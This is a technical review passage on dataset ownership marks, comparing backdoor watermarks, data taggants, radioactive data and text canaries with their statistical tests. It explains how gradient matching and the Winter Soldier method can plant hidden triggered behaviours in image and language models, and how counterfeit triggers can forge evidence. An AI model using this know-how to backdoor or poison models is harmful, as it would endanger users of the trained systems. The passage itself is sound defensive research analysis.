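Here $D_0$ is the company's training data without the disputed data $x$, $T(f,x)$ is the test result for model $f$, and $S$ is the set of results that count as positive. The null hypothesis $H_0$ is now that the company trained the model on $D_0$. The probability is over the randomness of training, whereas the paired test holds the model fixed and varies the inputs. The owner would have to train many models on $D_0$ to estimate the false positive rate directly. For a large commercial model, outsiders don't have the data and couldn't afford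 the training.

Zhang and colleagues show that estimating a test's false-positive rate by checking one model on other examples can badly underestimate it. Suppose that half of all models not trained on the data in question happen to respond unusually to one particular example and to no other. A tester who checks one of these models on thousands of other examples will find no false alarms, but the true false-positive rate for that example is 50%.

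The same thing could happen with a trigger. In the CIFAR-10 example, suppose the company never used the university's images but took many of its truck pictures from a dealer's website that puts a small checkerboard logo in the corner. Its model could learn to associate a checkerboard with "truck", and the university's test would then give a tiny p-value. The test could also be positive if the company fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained on the marked images, since backdoors can partly survive retraining.

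In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) object that existing backdoor watermark tests come with no proof that an honest model satisfies the null hypothesis, and that the researchers who designed the tests offer no theoretical or empirical support for their choice of margin.

The unmarked models in the table provide some support. They cover 12 combinations of dataset and model type, each tested with four triggers, and none of the 48 tests gave a false alarm. On images and text, the rises were so far below the 0.2 margin that a false alarm from a similar model seems unlikely. But one rise on COLLAB was about 0.1, half the margin. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model showed a rise of 0.086 for an elaborate, optimised trigger, compared with less than 0.0001 for a simple cross. Twelve models are also a small sample. Even if they were random draws from all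 innocent models, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

Publishing data can also affect models that never train on the original. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model trained on web pages about the books, but not the books themselves, would still give that name a higher probability than the alternatives. Similarly, other people may copy images from a marked dataset into their own collections. A company that trains on one of these collections has used the marked images but may never have seen the owner's licence.

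### Random secret labels

An owner who marks the data at random doesn't have to guess how models that weren't trained on it behave. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher can later rank all one billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. Only one number can come first, so if the model wasn't trained on the real number, the probability that the real number comes first is at most one in a billion. More generally, if the owner draws a mark uniformly from a set $\mathcal{X}$, independently of the model, the chance that the mark ranks in the top $k$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.

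This argument gives little protection if a backdoor watermark has only one random target label. If a CIFAR-10 model that wasn't trained on the watermarked data associates the checkerboard with some label, there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner chose the same label. Testing the checkerboard on thousands of images doesn't reduce that chance, because the owner made only one random choice.

Bouaziz and colleagues propose a design called data taggants, which uses many random choices instead. The dataset owner creates several secret images of random noise and draws a label for each at random, then alters the dataset so that models trained on it tend to give those images those labels.

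Suppose there are 20 secret inputs and ten classes. A model that never saw the marked data might label every noise image "frog". The owner's labels are random, so on average two of the 20 will also be "frog". Any other set of answers would match two labels on average as well. The number of matches $Z$ follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and a success probability of 1/10, so the probability of at least ten matches is

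$$P(Z \geq 10) = \sum_{z=10}^{20} \binom{20}{z}\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^z\left(\frac{9}{10}\right)^{20-z} \approx 7.15 \times 10^{-6}.$$

This probability is about 7 in a million. Five matches would be enough to meet a cut-off of 0.05. The calculation holds for any innocent model, however oddly it behaves, as long as the owner drew the labels uniformly and independently and the trainer had no access to them.

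If the service lists its $k$ most likely labels, the owner can count a match anywhere in the list and replace 1/10 with $k$ divided by the number of classes. Bouaziz and colleagues did this with the top ten labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the chance of a random match was 1%. They altered 0.1% of the images and used ten secret inputs. When the owner and the suspect used the same type of network and training method, an average of 87.5% of the secret labels appeared in the top ten. For a single model, eight matches out of ten would have a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-15}$.

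The test was much weaker when the owner prepared the marks with a small ResNet and the suspect trained a different type of network with different image processing. Only one label in ten matched. Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.016 for this case by combining the results of four models. An owner may have only one suspect model, and one match in ten would then give a p-value of about 0.10, which isn't significant at the usual cut-off.

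How they selected the secret inputs could also affect the guarantee. They generated 20 and kept the ten that scored best in their optimisation. If this favoured labels that models tend to give to noise anyway, the labels would no longer be uniformly random. The results show little sign of this, since no secret label appeared in any model's top ten when they altered only 0.001% of the images.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) directly checks the binomial calculation. It studies watermarks for models rather than datasets, but the statistics are the same. The researchers ran 36,000 tests per dataset on unmarked models and on models marked with a different key. With 50 secret inputs, ten classes and a threshold of 11 matches, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.935%. The observed rates were 0.925% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.966%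 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images).

If a mark doesn't allow such a calculation, an owner can estimate the false-positive rate from clean models. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) does this for a mark in language models' responses. The researchers found no false positives in three clean base models. If a tester sees none in $n$ trials, the true rate is below $1-\beta^{1/n}$ with confidence $1-\beta$. They calculated this limit for each model and used the highest to set a threshold of 22 marked responses out of 100. The threshold is reliable only if the suspect's base model behaves like one of those three.

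A low false-positive rate matters even more when an owner screens many models. At a rate of 5%, an owner who tests 1,000 models that were not trained on their data should expect 50 false alarms. *LiteGuard* (2026), which identifies copied models from their behaviour, warns that a false accusation can lead to needless legal proceedings and serious damage to a company's reputation. It recommends treating a match as preliminary evidence.

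### Counterfeit triggers

Even when a test rules out chance, the owner's trigger may not be the only one that works. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, first posted in November 2024, Li and colleagues consider a company that responds to an accusation by producing its own trigger.

After finding the marked images and the target label, the company trains a clean model on the remaining images. It then trains a small generator to turn random noise into a new trigger. One part of the generator's loss makes the accused model respond to the new trigger as it does to the original, and the other part makes the clean model treat both triggers alike.

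Li and colleagues tested counterfeits of six kinds of backdoor watermark on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, using two types of network and a watermarking rate of 10%. Two of the watermarks came in two shapes, which made 32 combinations in all. The counterfeits produced the target label for 86.9% to 100% of test images. They looked clearly different from the originals, and some performed better in the paired test:

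| Original mark | Dataset and network | p-value, owner's trigger | p-value, counterfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets cross | CIFAR-10, ResNet | $1.2 \times 10^{-173}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-173}$ |
| Blended line | CIFAR-10, ResNet | $5.0 \times 10^{-54}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-121}$ |
| Blended cross | ImageNet, ResNet | $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-65}$ |
| Near-invisible pattern | CIFAR-10, VGG | $3.7 \times 10^{-184}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-115}$ |

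On clean models, the p-value was 1 for both the original triggers and the counterfeits.

Li and colleagues also prove that any test based only on a model's behaviour can be forged in this way. The proof assumes that the company can find a trigger with the same effect as the original, so their argument depends mostly on experiments showing that such triggers are easy to find.

A counterfeit watermark works on the company's model but not on clean ones, so it is further evidence that the model contains a backdoor. But it weakens the owner's claim to have planted that backdoor, because the company can present the counterfeit as its own mark. Li and colleagues argue that existing schemes can't settle this dispute because they don't establish when a mark was created. Most datasets circulate through download links, which leave no permanent record of it. Li and colleagues suggest that owners register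 a timestamped record of the trigger before releasing the dataset.

Li and colleagues say that the counterfeits get worse if the company can identify fewer than about 80% of the marked images, and they tested the attack only on datasets with a single watermark.

An accuser can also try to fake evidence that a model was trained on a dataset the trainer never used, which *DATABench* (2025) calls "forgery". These attacks rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make an existing model give a wrong answer. A dishonest accuser could search for a pattern that pushes the company's model towards some label, then claim to have planted it years earlier. *DATABench* tested nine auditing methods against five forgery attacks and 17 ways of hiding a dataset's use, and found none of the methods sufficiently robust or distinctive. Random labels don't solve this problem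 unless the accuser can show that they drew the labels before getting access to the model.

### Showing the trigger during verification

A company that keeps the triggered inputs from a paired test can look for what they have in common, then block or clean any input with that pattern or retrain the model to ignore it. The next test may come out negative even though the company still benefits from the data. *CertDW* (2025) notes that existing methods assume a faithful verification process, which a company hiding its use of the data has little reason to provide.

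Guo, Li and colleagues, in *ZeroMark*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2024 conference, propose a test that never sends the trigger to the suspect model. It uses the model's decision boundary, where the model is undecided between the target label and the next most likely one. If $f_y(x)$ is the model's score for label $y$, the boundary of the target label $t$ consists of the inputs for which

$$f_t(x) - \max_{y \neq t} f_y(x) = 0.$$

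The owner starts with an ordinary image and changes it until it reaches the nearest point on this boundary. The owner then adds small random noise many times and uses the changes in the model's answer to estimate the gradient, the direction of change that most favours the target label. In a marked model, adding the trigger is an effective way to get the target label, so the gradient tends to point partly towards the trigger. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for BadNets marks, in the limit of infinitely many marked examples.

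On their computer, the owner measures the cosine similarity between the gradient and the trigger, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The owner subtracts the average similarity to random patterns, repeats the procedure for other labels, and uses a paired t-test to check whether the target label stands out. The method needs only the labels the model returns.

For a BadNets mark on CIFAR-10, the highest similarities averaged 0.102 for the target label and 0.028 for the others, with a p-value of $10^{-45}$. Across four kinds of mark and two image datasets, p-values ranged from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-67}$ for marked models and were at least 0.74 for unmarked models or wrong triggers. As with the original paired test, the unmarked models tested were too few to establish how often unmarked models would test positive.

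Guo and colleagues measured how much the queries reveal by calculating their mutual information with the marked images. A higher score means that the two share more information. For the same BadNets mark, the score was 64.3 for inputs with the full trigger, 18.1 for the boundary images and 15.9 for ordinary images. Distorting the trigger before sending it lowered the score only to 56.6.

The test takes about 30 minutes on CIFAR-10 and doesn't work for marks without a fixed target label. Guo and colleagues have not proved that a company can't recover the trigger from the boundary images. The company has the model's weights, so it could calculate the gradients at those images more accurately than the owner can. It may not need those gradients, since it can also learn the trigger from the released dataset.

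## Can a provenance mark be designed so that it could not be used as an attack?

An owner can design a mark that gives little power to anyone who learns its secret, for example by planting correct answers instead of errors, or by tying the planted answers to inputs that nobody would meet in practice. But the owner could use the procedures that plant most of these marks to plant harmful behaviour too, so a harmless mark does not make the technique harmless.

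### Errors that nobody can aim

Yiming Li led the work on the first dataset watermarks, which planted a single target label. In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022), Li, Bai and colleagues later raised the main objection to this design, which is that a leaked trigger, like the university's checkerboard, puts every model trained on the data at risk, including those of authorised users.

Their solution keeps the trigger but drops the target label. The simpler version is the random-label mark mentioned earlier, which makes a model misclassify stamped images into scattered classes. In the clean-label version, the owner leaves the labels alone and calculates a faint perturbation for each image, chosen to make a trained model's answers both wrong and uncertain.

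Li and colleagues measure how scattered the answers are with a quantity they call dispersibility. Take the triggered test images whose true class is $j$, and let $P_i^{(j)}$ be the share of them that the model assigns to class $i$. The entropy of these shares is zero if every image gets the same answer, and highest if the answers are spread evenly. Dispersibility is the average entropy over the $K$ classes, weighted by the number of images $N_j$ in each:

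$$D_p = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{N_j}{N} \left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i^{(j)} \log P_i^{(j)}\right).$$

With ten classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is about 2.30. The experiments altered 10% of CIFAR-10 and compared the new marks with existing attacks, including Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack with a target label.

| Mark or attack | Accuracy on clean images | Trigger success rate | Dispersibility |
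|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53% | – | – |
| BadNets | 91.52% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Sleeper Agent | 86.06% | 70.60% | 1.01 |
| Untargeted, random labels | 90.59% | 92.30% | 2.25 |
| Untargeted, clean-label | 86.99% | 89.80% | 1.26 |

The random-label mark scatters the model's answers almost as widely as possible. The clean-label mark scatters them only a little more than Sleeper Agent does, and Sleeper Agent's answers vary because it often fails to produce its target label. The clean-label mark also lowers accuracy by more than five percentage points for every honest user, even if the trigger never leaks.

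Without a target label to look for, the owner tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the true label by more than 0.25 on average. On CIFAR-10, the p-values were $10^{-36}$ for the random-label mark and $10^{-14}$ for the clean-label one. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, they were $10^{-10}$ and 0.0032. The test could wrongly flag an unmarked model whose predictions are easy to disturb. On an unmarked ImageNet model, the clean-label trigger lowered the true label's probability by 0.14, more than half the 0.25 margin.

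Dispersibility is also a limited measure of safety. It describes how answers vary across many images, but a classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. Someone with access to the model could try the trigger on several images and keep one that produces the answer they want.

An attacker does not always need to choose which error a model makes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their mark resists existing backdoor defences and that attackers could use it, but they consider the threat minor because nobody can choose the model's wrong answer. Yet in the same year Yiming Li co-wrote *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022), which describes an attack of this type on models that locate and label the objects in a picture, used for tasks such as spotting pedestrians. They put a white patch on some objects in the training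 images and shrank the boxes marking those objects to zero size, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

One detector trained on this data had an average precision of 36.9% on ordinary images and 10.6% when the objects carried patches. A detector trained on clean data still reached 35.2% with the same patches, so the patches weren't simply covering the objects. A printed patch also hid a real pair of scissors and a phone. This attack is more predictable than the watermark, which causes scattered errors, because it makes the detector fail in one way, by missing the object. But Luo and colleagues describe making an object escape detection as more threatening than fooling a classifier, and the attack needs no target label.

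### Correct answers on strange images

Guo, Li and colleagues, in *Domain Watermark*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2023 conference, argue that no backdoor watermark can be truly harmless, because the owner recognises the mark by its errors. They reverse the idea, so that a marked model correctly classifies some images that other models get wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small network to restyle images without changing their class. The training looks for a style whose features have as little as possible in common with those of the originals, so that a model trained on ordinary images fails on restyled ones.
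2. Make faint changes to some ordinary images, so that training on them teaches a model to handle the style. The restyled images themselves would stand out in a released dataset.
3. Release the changed images with their correct labels.
4. Query a suspect model with ordinary images and restyled copies, and compare the probabilities of the true label. If the probability falls by clearly less than 0.25, conclude that the model was trained on the dataset.

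The second step uses gradient matching. Each training example's gradient determines the direction in which it pushes a model's weights. The owner adjusts each pixel of the ordinary images by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, until these images push the weights in nearly the same direction as the restyled images would.

On CIFAR-10, marked models classified 90% of restyled images correctly, compared with 13% for unmarked models. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 58% and 6%. The ownership test flagged the marked models, with p-values of $10^{-54}$ and $10^{-6}$, and did not flag the unmarked ones.

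Guo and colleagues propose two measures of harm. The harmful degree $H$ is the share of verification images that the marked model $\hat{C}$ gets wrong. The relative harmful degree $\hat{H}$ subtracts the share that an unmarked model $C$ would get wrong anyway:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{C}(\hat{x}_i) \neq y_i\}, \qquad \hat{H} = H - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{C(\hat{x}_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

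Here $\hat{x}_i$ is a verification image, $y_i$ is its true label, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All the marks below altered 10% of the data.

| Mark | $H$, CIFAR-10 | $\hat{H}$, CIFAR-10 | $H$, Tiny-ImageNet | $\hat{H}$, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Untargeted, random labels | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
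| Untargeted, clean-label | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Domain watermark | 0.10 | −0.77 | 0.42 | −0.52 |

By these measures, the untargeted marks are nearly as harmful as BadNets, although their dispersibility is much higher. The harmful degree counts errors of any kind, while dispersibility describes whether a thief can choose the error. Neither measures how serious an error is. The domain watermark's negative scores mean that marked models made fewer mistakes on restyled images than unmarked models did, although the marked models still got 42% wrong on Tiny-ImageNet.

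A mark based on good performance has its own weakness, because an innocent company's model might also cope well with strange images. Guo and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. When they trained unmarked CIFAR-10 models on heavily varied images (rotated, flipped and recoloured), accuracy on restyled images rose to 30%, but the test still did not flag them. They argue that a false alarm is unlikely because there are so many possible styles and the owner keeps the chosen one secret. For disputed cases, they propose an official body that could inspect the company's registered training data.

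The evidence of harmlessness is also incomplete. Guo and colleagues write that they take the altered images from a single class because this makes the optimisation more effective, and their plot of a model's features shows restyled images from that class only. A model could classify those images correctly by learning to predict that class whenever the style is present, which would be an ordinary backdoor. The harmful degree would still be low if the verification images also come from that class. The paper gives no separate results for restyled images of other classes, which would show whether the model had learned such a backdoor.

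### A secret direction in the features

Radioactive data, the older technique of slightly shifting images' features, teaches a model neither errors nor a new skill. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) uses the last step of an image classifier. By that step, the network has turned an image $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers called features, $\phi(x)$. It scores each class $i$ by multiplying the features by that class's weights, $w_i^\top \phi(x)$, and outputs the highest-scoring class.

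For each class, the owner draws a random direction $u_i$ in the space of features. The owner then changes the pixels of some images in that class so that their features move a little along $u_i$, and leaves the labels alone. Training on these images tends to turn the class weights $w_i$ towards $u_i$. With access to the weights, the owner can measure this with the cosine similarity

$$c(u_i, w_i) = \frac{u_i^\top w_i}{\|u_i\|\,\|w_i\|}.$$

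If the model never trained on the marked images, $u_i$ is a random direction unrelated to $w_i$, so their cosine similarity has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/d$. With 512 features, the standard deviation is about 0.044, and a similarity of at least 0.2 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. The owner combines the p-values of all the classes into one. As with random secret labels, the owner can calculate the false-alarm rate because the secret was drawn at random.

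A network trained from scratch has different features from the network the owner used to make the marks, so the owner passes unmarked images through both and fits a linear map from one set of features to the other. Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and obtained a p-value of about $10^{-4}$. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of normal, which is also how much it varied between training runs. Two public models that had not been trained on marked data gave unremarkable p-values of 0.15 and 0.51.

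The paper measures harm only by accuracy. Someone who learned the direction $u_i$ could in principle raise the score of class $i$ by moving a new image's features along it, because the class weights now lean that way. How much this would help depends on the share of marked data. In one experiment, the researchers marked half of the images and retrained only the last layer of the classifier. The class weights then had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the direction they have without marking, so the mark had changed them considerably. The paper doesn't test whether a thief could exploit this.

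The main drawback is the access the test requires. An owner who sees only the model's outputs can check whether its loss is lower on marked images than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when at least 20% of the training data was marked. The owner can also train a copy of the model on its outputs and examine the copy's weights. This worked with 2% of the data marked, but it needs the full list of probabilities and many queries.

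Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried a clean-label backdoor for comparison. They blended a visible random noise pattern into the images of one class. The trained model was more confident about images with the pattern in about 90% of cases, but any other random noise had the same effect. The higher confidence therefore couldn't show that the model had trained on images with that particular pattern.

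### Noise images with random labels

Data taggants, introduced earlier for their statistical test, also avoid planting a trigger that works on ordinary pictures. Someone who steals one of the secret noise images can make the model label that image a frog, for example, but does not gain a sticker that would make the model misclassify a stop sign.

Bouaziz and colleagues plant these answers with the same gradient-matching approach as the domain watermark. For a noise image with the secret label "frog", the owner selects some real pictures of frogs and changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Training on the changed pictures then pushes the model's weights in the direction that training on the noise image, labelled "frog", would push them. The owner never releases the noise image. The procedure averages over random crops and other variations so that the changes still work in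 a stranger's training run, and it penalises changes that people would notice.

Altering 0.1% of ImageNet this way left accuracy at 64.2%, the same as without the mark. The planted effect was modest even in the best-matched experiment, where most of the secret labels reached the model's top ten but only 10% were its top prediction. Putting the noise images directly into the dataset worked better, with 85% of the labels becoming the top prediction, but anyone who looked through the data could find the images.

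Bouaziz and colleagues call their method "non-backdoor", but whether that label is accurate depends on how one defines a backdoor. The model does give a planted answer to a secret input and behaves normally otherwise. Unlike a typical backdoor trigger, the secret input has no natural use and can't easily be attached to anything else. As evidence that the method is harmless, they report unchanged accuracy on ordinary images. They didn't test what happens if someone blends the noise used as the secret input into an ordinary picture.

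### Hard images that leave a trace

*HoneyImage* removes the trigger altogether. The method makes a few of the owner's own images easier to recognise later as training data, in three steps:

1. Split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, and use each to classify the half it hasn't seen. Select the images with the highest loss, which are the hardest to classify without having trained on them.
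2. Train one model without these images and another with them. Adjust the images by at most 4 brightness levels per pixel to widen the gap between the two models' losses, then retrain the second model and repeat, for 20 rounds.
3. Release the adjusted images with their correct labels.

The owner later tests a suspect model on the images and compares its loss on each one with the loss of a model that the owner trained without that image. If the suspect model's loss is much lower, the owner concludes that it trained on the image. In tests on ISIC, a set of photographs of skin lesions, the gap in loss between models trained with and without the images was usually between 1 and 10, compared with mostly between 0.0001 and 0.1 for randomly chosen private images.

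*HoneyImage* measures harm as the share of verification images that a model classifies correctly after training on them. The score was 98.8% on ISIC, compared with 1.0% for BadNets. The comparison favours *HoneyImage* because the model has trained on these images with their correct labels. The score doesn't measure how the altered images affect the model's answers to other pictures. Still, a thief would have little to use, since the images have no pattern to copy onto a new input.

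*HoneyImage* provides weaker evidence in other ways. Its test of a single image wrongly flagged models trained without that image in 13% of cases on ISIC and 17.5% on OrganMNIST, a set of abdominal organ scans. It distinguished models trained on the owner's data from other models better than BadNets did on ISIC, but less well on OrganMNIST and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The owner also has no random secret from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. As with the domain watermark, a company's model could have a lower loss on hard images because it is better than the owner's model, even if it never trained on them.

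### A harmless payload or a harmless method

"Harmless" can mean that nobody can do damage by triggering a particular payload, or that the method can't plant a damaging payload at all. The experiments above test payloads, but a company that downloads a marked dataset also has to consider what else the owner could have planted with the same method.

The random-label version of the untargeted watermark fails the second test because it becomes a BadNets attack if the owner gives the stamped images one label instead of random ones.

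Gradient matching is more sophisticated, but it is just as flexible. Let $Q$ be a list of inputs $q$ with the answers $r$ that someone wants to plant. The procedure looks for small changes $\delta_j$ to the selected training images $x_j$, with labels $y_j$, that maximise

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\Theta \sum_{(q,r) \in Q} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(q), r),\; \nabla_\Theta \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_j + \delta_j), y_j)\right),$$

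where $\nabla_\Theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The published methods add details of their own, but they differ mainly in what goes into $Q$:

| Method | Inputs in $Q$ | Planted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent (attack) | Ordinary images with a trigger | The attacker's label |
| Domain watermark | Restyled images | Their true labels |
| Data taggants | Random noise | Random labels |

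Guo et al. and Bouaziz et al. both say they took gradient matching from work on poisoning attacks. To turn a domain watermark into an attack, the owner would keep the restyled images in $Q$ and replace their true labels with a wrong one, so that the style becomes the trigger.

Neither group tested exactly this change, but their papers contain related evidence. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, Sleeper Agent produced the attacker's label for 93% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 87% on Tiny-ImageNet. The method can therefore carry a harmful payload, although not reliably. In the untargeted watermark experiments, Sleeper Agent succeeded only 71% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 6% on the ImageNet subset, also with 10% of the data altered.

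Bouaziz and colleagues replaced their noise images with real test images, which they describe as similar to repurposing a poisoning attack. With 0.1% of the data altered, the planted label appeared in the model's top ten predictions for 27.5% of the real images, compared with 87.5% of the noise images. It never ranked first, so it was never the model's actual answer. This suggests that planting an answer is harder when the input is a natural image. An owner who alters little data might therefore be able to mark a dataset without creating a working attack. However, this is a practical limit observed at one watermarking rate, and an attacker could alter more of the data.

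The same approach works on text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used it to make language models associate a random prompt with a random response, without putting either in the training data. They present this as a way to protect datasets, but they also write that it can "stealthily enforce arbitrary hidden behaviors" and use the word "backdooring" in their subtitle. They planted only random responses, so their experiments don't show how well the method would plant a harmful one.

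Radioactive data could probably be turned into an attack too. An attacker could replace the random direction with the direction in which a particular sticker moves an image's features. Training might then link the sticker to the marked class, as in a clean-label backdoor. Sablayrolles and colleagues didn't try this, but they note that their secret direction is similar to a backdoor's trigger, and they call their own changes to the data clean-label "attacks".

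*HoneyImage* would be the hardest of the five to misuse. Its objective concerns only the loss on the released images under their true labels, so an attacker can't use it to specify other inputs and the answers a model should give for them. To cause errors on new inputs, an attacker would have to replace the objective, which would make it a different method.

For the other four, knowing which method an owner used doesn't tell a user whether the mark is harmless. A clean-label image with a faint perturbation could come from a domain watermark or from Sleeper Agent, and both leave accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 91%. The user would need to know what the owner put in $Q$, but the owner has to keep that secret for the ownership test to work.

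## How do marks and attacks compare in language models?

An attacker can plant a simple backdoor in a language model with a few hundred documents, and a backdoor planted early in training can survive the later stages. Some provenance marks for text are also backdoors. Others only change how likely a model is to use certain words. These create no backdoor for a thief to trigger, but in experiments so far they have needed a larger share of the text, more repetition or closer access to the model.

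Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, much of which comes from the public web. They then post-train it to act as an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example conversations and adjusting it towards the answers people prefer. Someone who publishes altered text on the web normally reaches only the pretraining data, and their text is a tiny share of it.

Most work on dataset ownership has used images, according to a survey by Li and colleagues. A language model writes text instead of picking a label from a short list, so the owner of a text dataset has to look for the mark in that text or in the probabilities the model gives to tokens.

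### Canaries

A canary is a piece of text that an owner plants because it is very unlikely to occur anywhere else. The random nine-digit numbers in the news publisher example are canaries. Owners can also insert strings of random characters or replace some letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets.

These changes can damage the text. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) replaced letters in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions, with look-alikes. LLaMA-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 52.2% on the original questions to 40.8% on the altered ones, though it hadn't trained on either version. The altered questions were harder for the model to process because unfamiliar letters change how words are split into tokens.

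Other canaries look like ordinary prose. An owner can add an invented fact to a document and later check whether a model has learned it. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five types of canary: rare words, novel phrases, unusual word order, invented claims and identifiers in code comments. One of the phrases links a kind of cryptography to a made-up "Weinberg transform". The owner compares the probabilities that a suspect model assigns to 30 canary queries and to matched control queries.

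Weinberg reports an AUC of 0.892 over 36,000 trials. AUC is the probability that a model trained on the canaries scores higher than one that wasn't, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The test detected between 33% and 78% of the models trained on the canaries, depending on model size and the number of canaries.

These figures all come from simulations, not from a language model. Each trial draws 30 random numbers from a bell curve to stand for a model's responses. If the simulated model is supposed to have trained on canaries, Weinberg shifts the curve by an amount that depends on the type of canary, the size of the model and the share of marked text. Weinberg based these amounts on earlier studies of how models memorise text.

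The results therefore largely repeat the assumptions. Unusual word order comes last because the simulation gives it the smallest advantage. The AUC of 0.864 after someone paraphrases the whole dataset depends on 31% of the canaries surviving. Weinberg suggests that the test could give a court odds of about 73 to 1 in favour of the owner, but those odds come from the same simulation. The simulation shows how the statistics would work if real models responded as assumed, and Weinberg says the main next step is testing on real models.

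A canary also has to appear in the released text, where a trainer might find it. The method in *Winter Soldier* avoids this because neither the secret prompt nor its response is in the data. Bouaziz and colleagues pretrained language models from scratch with less than 0.005% of the tokens altered. The ownership test gave a p-value below $10^{-55}$, and the alterations did not lower the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Of the marks for text described here, this one is most clearly a backdoor, with the prompt as its trigger and the response as its payload.

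### Traces of watermarked text

Content watermarks, which identify text written by a particular system, can also mark a dataset. A common type works as follows:

1. Before the model writes each token, a secret key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part.
2. The system raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often.
3. Anyone with the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens.

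If half of the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. For $n$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the usual measure of the excess is

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}.$$

A dataset owner can have a watermarking model paraphrase their documents and release only the paraphrases. Another model trained on them tends to pick up a weak preference for the "green" tokens that the watermark favors. Researchers call such text "radioactive", a term already used for images that leave a secret direction in a classifier's weights.

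In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) measured how much marked text this requires. They used one model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 1,500 documents about invented people and events. They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups and paraphrased each group with its own key. They mixed the paraphrases into fine-tuning runs of 131 million tokens and varied the number of passes over the marked text. For comparison, they trained matching models on the original documents.

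In their test, the owner feeds the marked documents to the suspect model and checks, at each position, whether the token the model ranks as most likely to come next is green. The model's written answers alone aren't enough because, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain, the text a model writes by itself contains too weak a signal after such light exposure.

The table shows the AUC of this test.

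| Documents per key (approx.) | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 375 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 190 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one pass, the test was little better than guessing for the smaller groups. The perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence because each comes from only two positive and two negative trials, compared with 96 of each in the last row.

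Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ran membership inference tests, which need no mark, on the original documents. The simplest test had an AUC of at least 0.97 in every setting. The tests were more sensitive than the watermark, but they require access to the model's losses and either similar text that the model never saw or other models for comparison. They need this comparison to calibrate their false-alarm rate, whereas a watermark's false-alarm rate holds without it because the owner picks the key at random.

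The second experiment was closer to pretraining, with about 10 billion tokens in each run. A single pass over half of the documents added about 500,000 marked tokens, or 0.005% of the run, and the test couldn't distinguish the marked models from unmarked ones. In models trained from scratch, the signal became clear after eight passes, and after 16 the p-value reached one in a million, the smallest the test could give. The signal was weaker in models that started from Qwen's existing weights, and the test never cleanly separated them from their unmarked counterparts. Each schedule again had only two marked and two unmarked models.

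One of the two keys scored higher than the other even in some models that had never seen marked text. To prevent false alarms, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had compared the owner's key with a million random keys and used its rank among them as the p-value. This gives the right false-alarm rate on average over many keys, but an owner has only one. An unlucky key could falsely flag many models if they share the same quirk, for instance because they started from the same weights. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners may need to test keys on unmarked models first and keep one that doesn't score high on them.

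### Word pairs

Huang and colleagues designed a mark that an owner can detect from generated text alone. It makes certain pairs of words appear together more often than they otherwise would. The owner lists the words that rank roughly 50th to 500th by frequency in the dataset and draws 250 pairs at random as the secret key. The owner then uses a language model to find examples that contain exactly one word of a secret pair and to assess whether adding the missing word, or removing the one already there, would preserve the meaning. A second model makes only the chosen edits.

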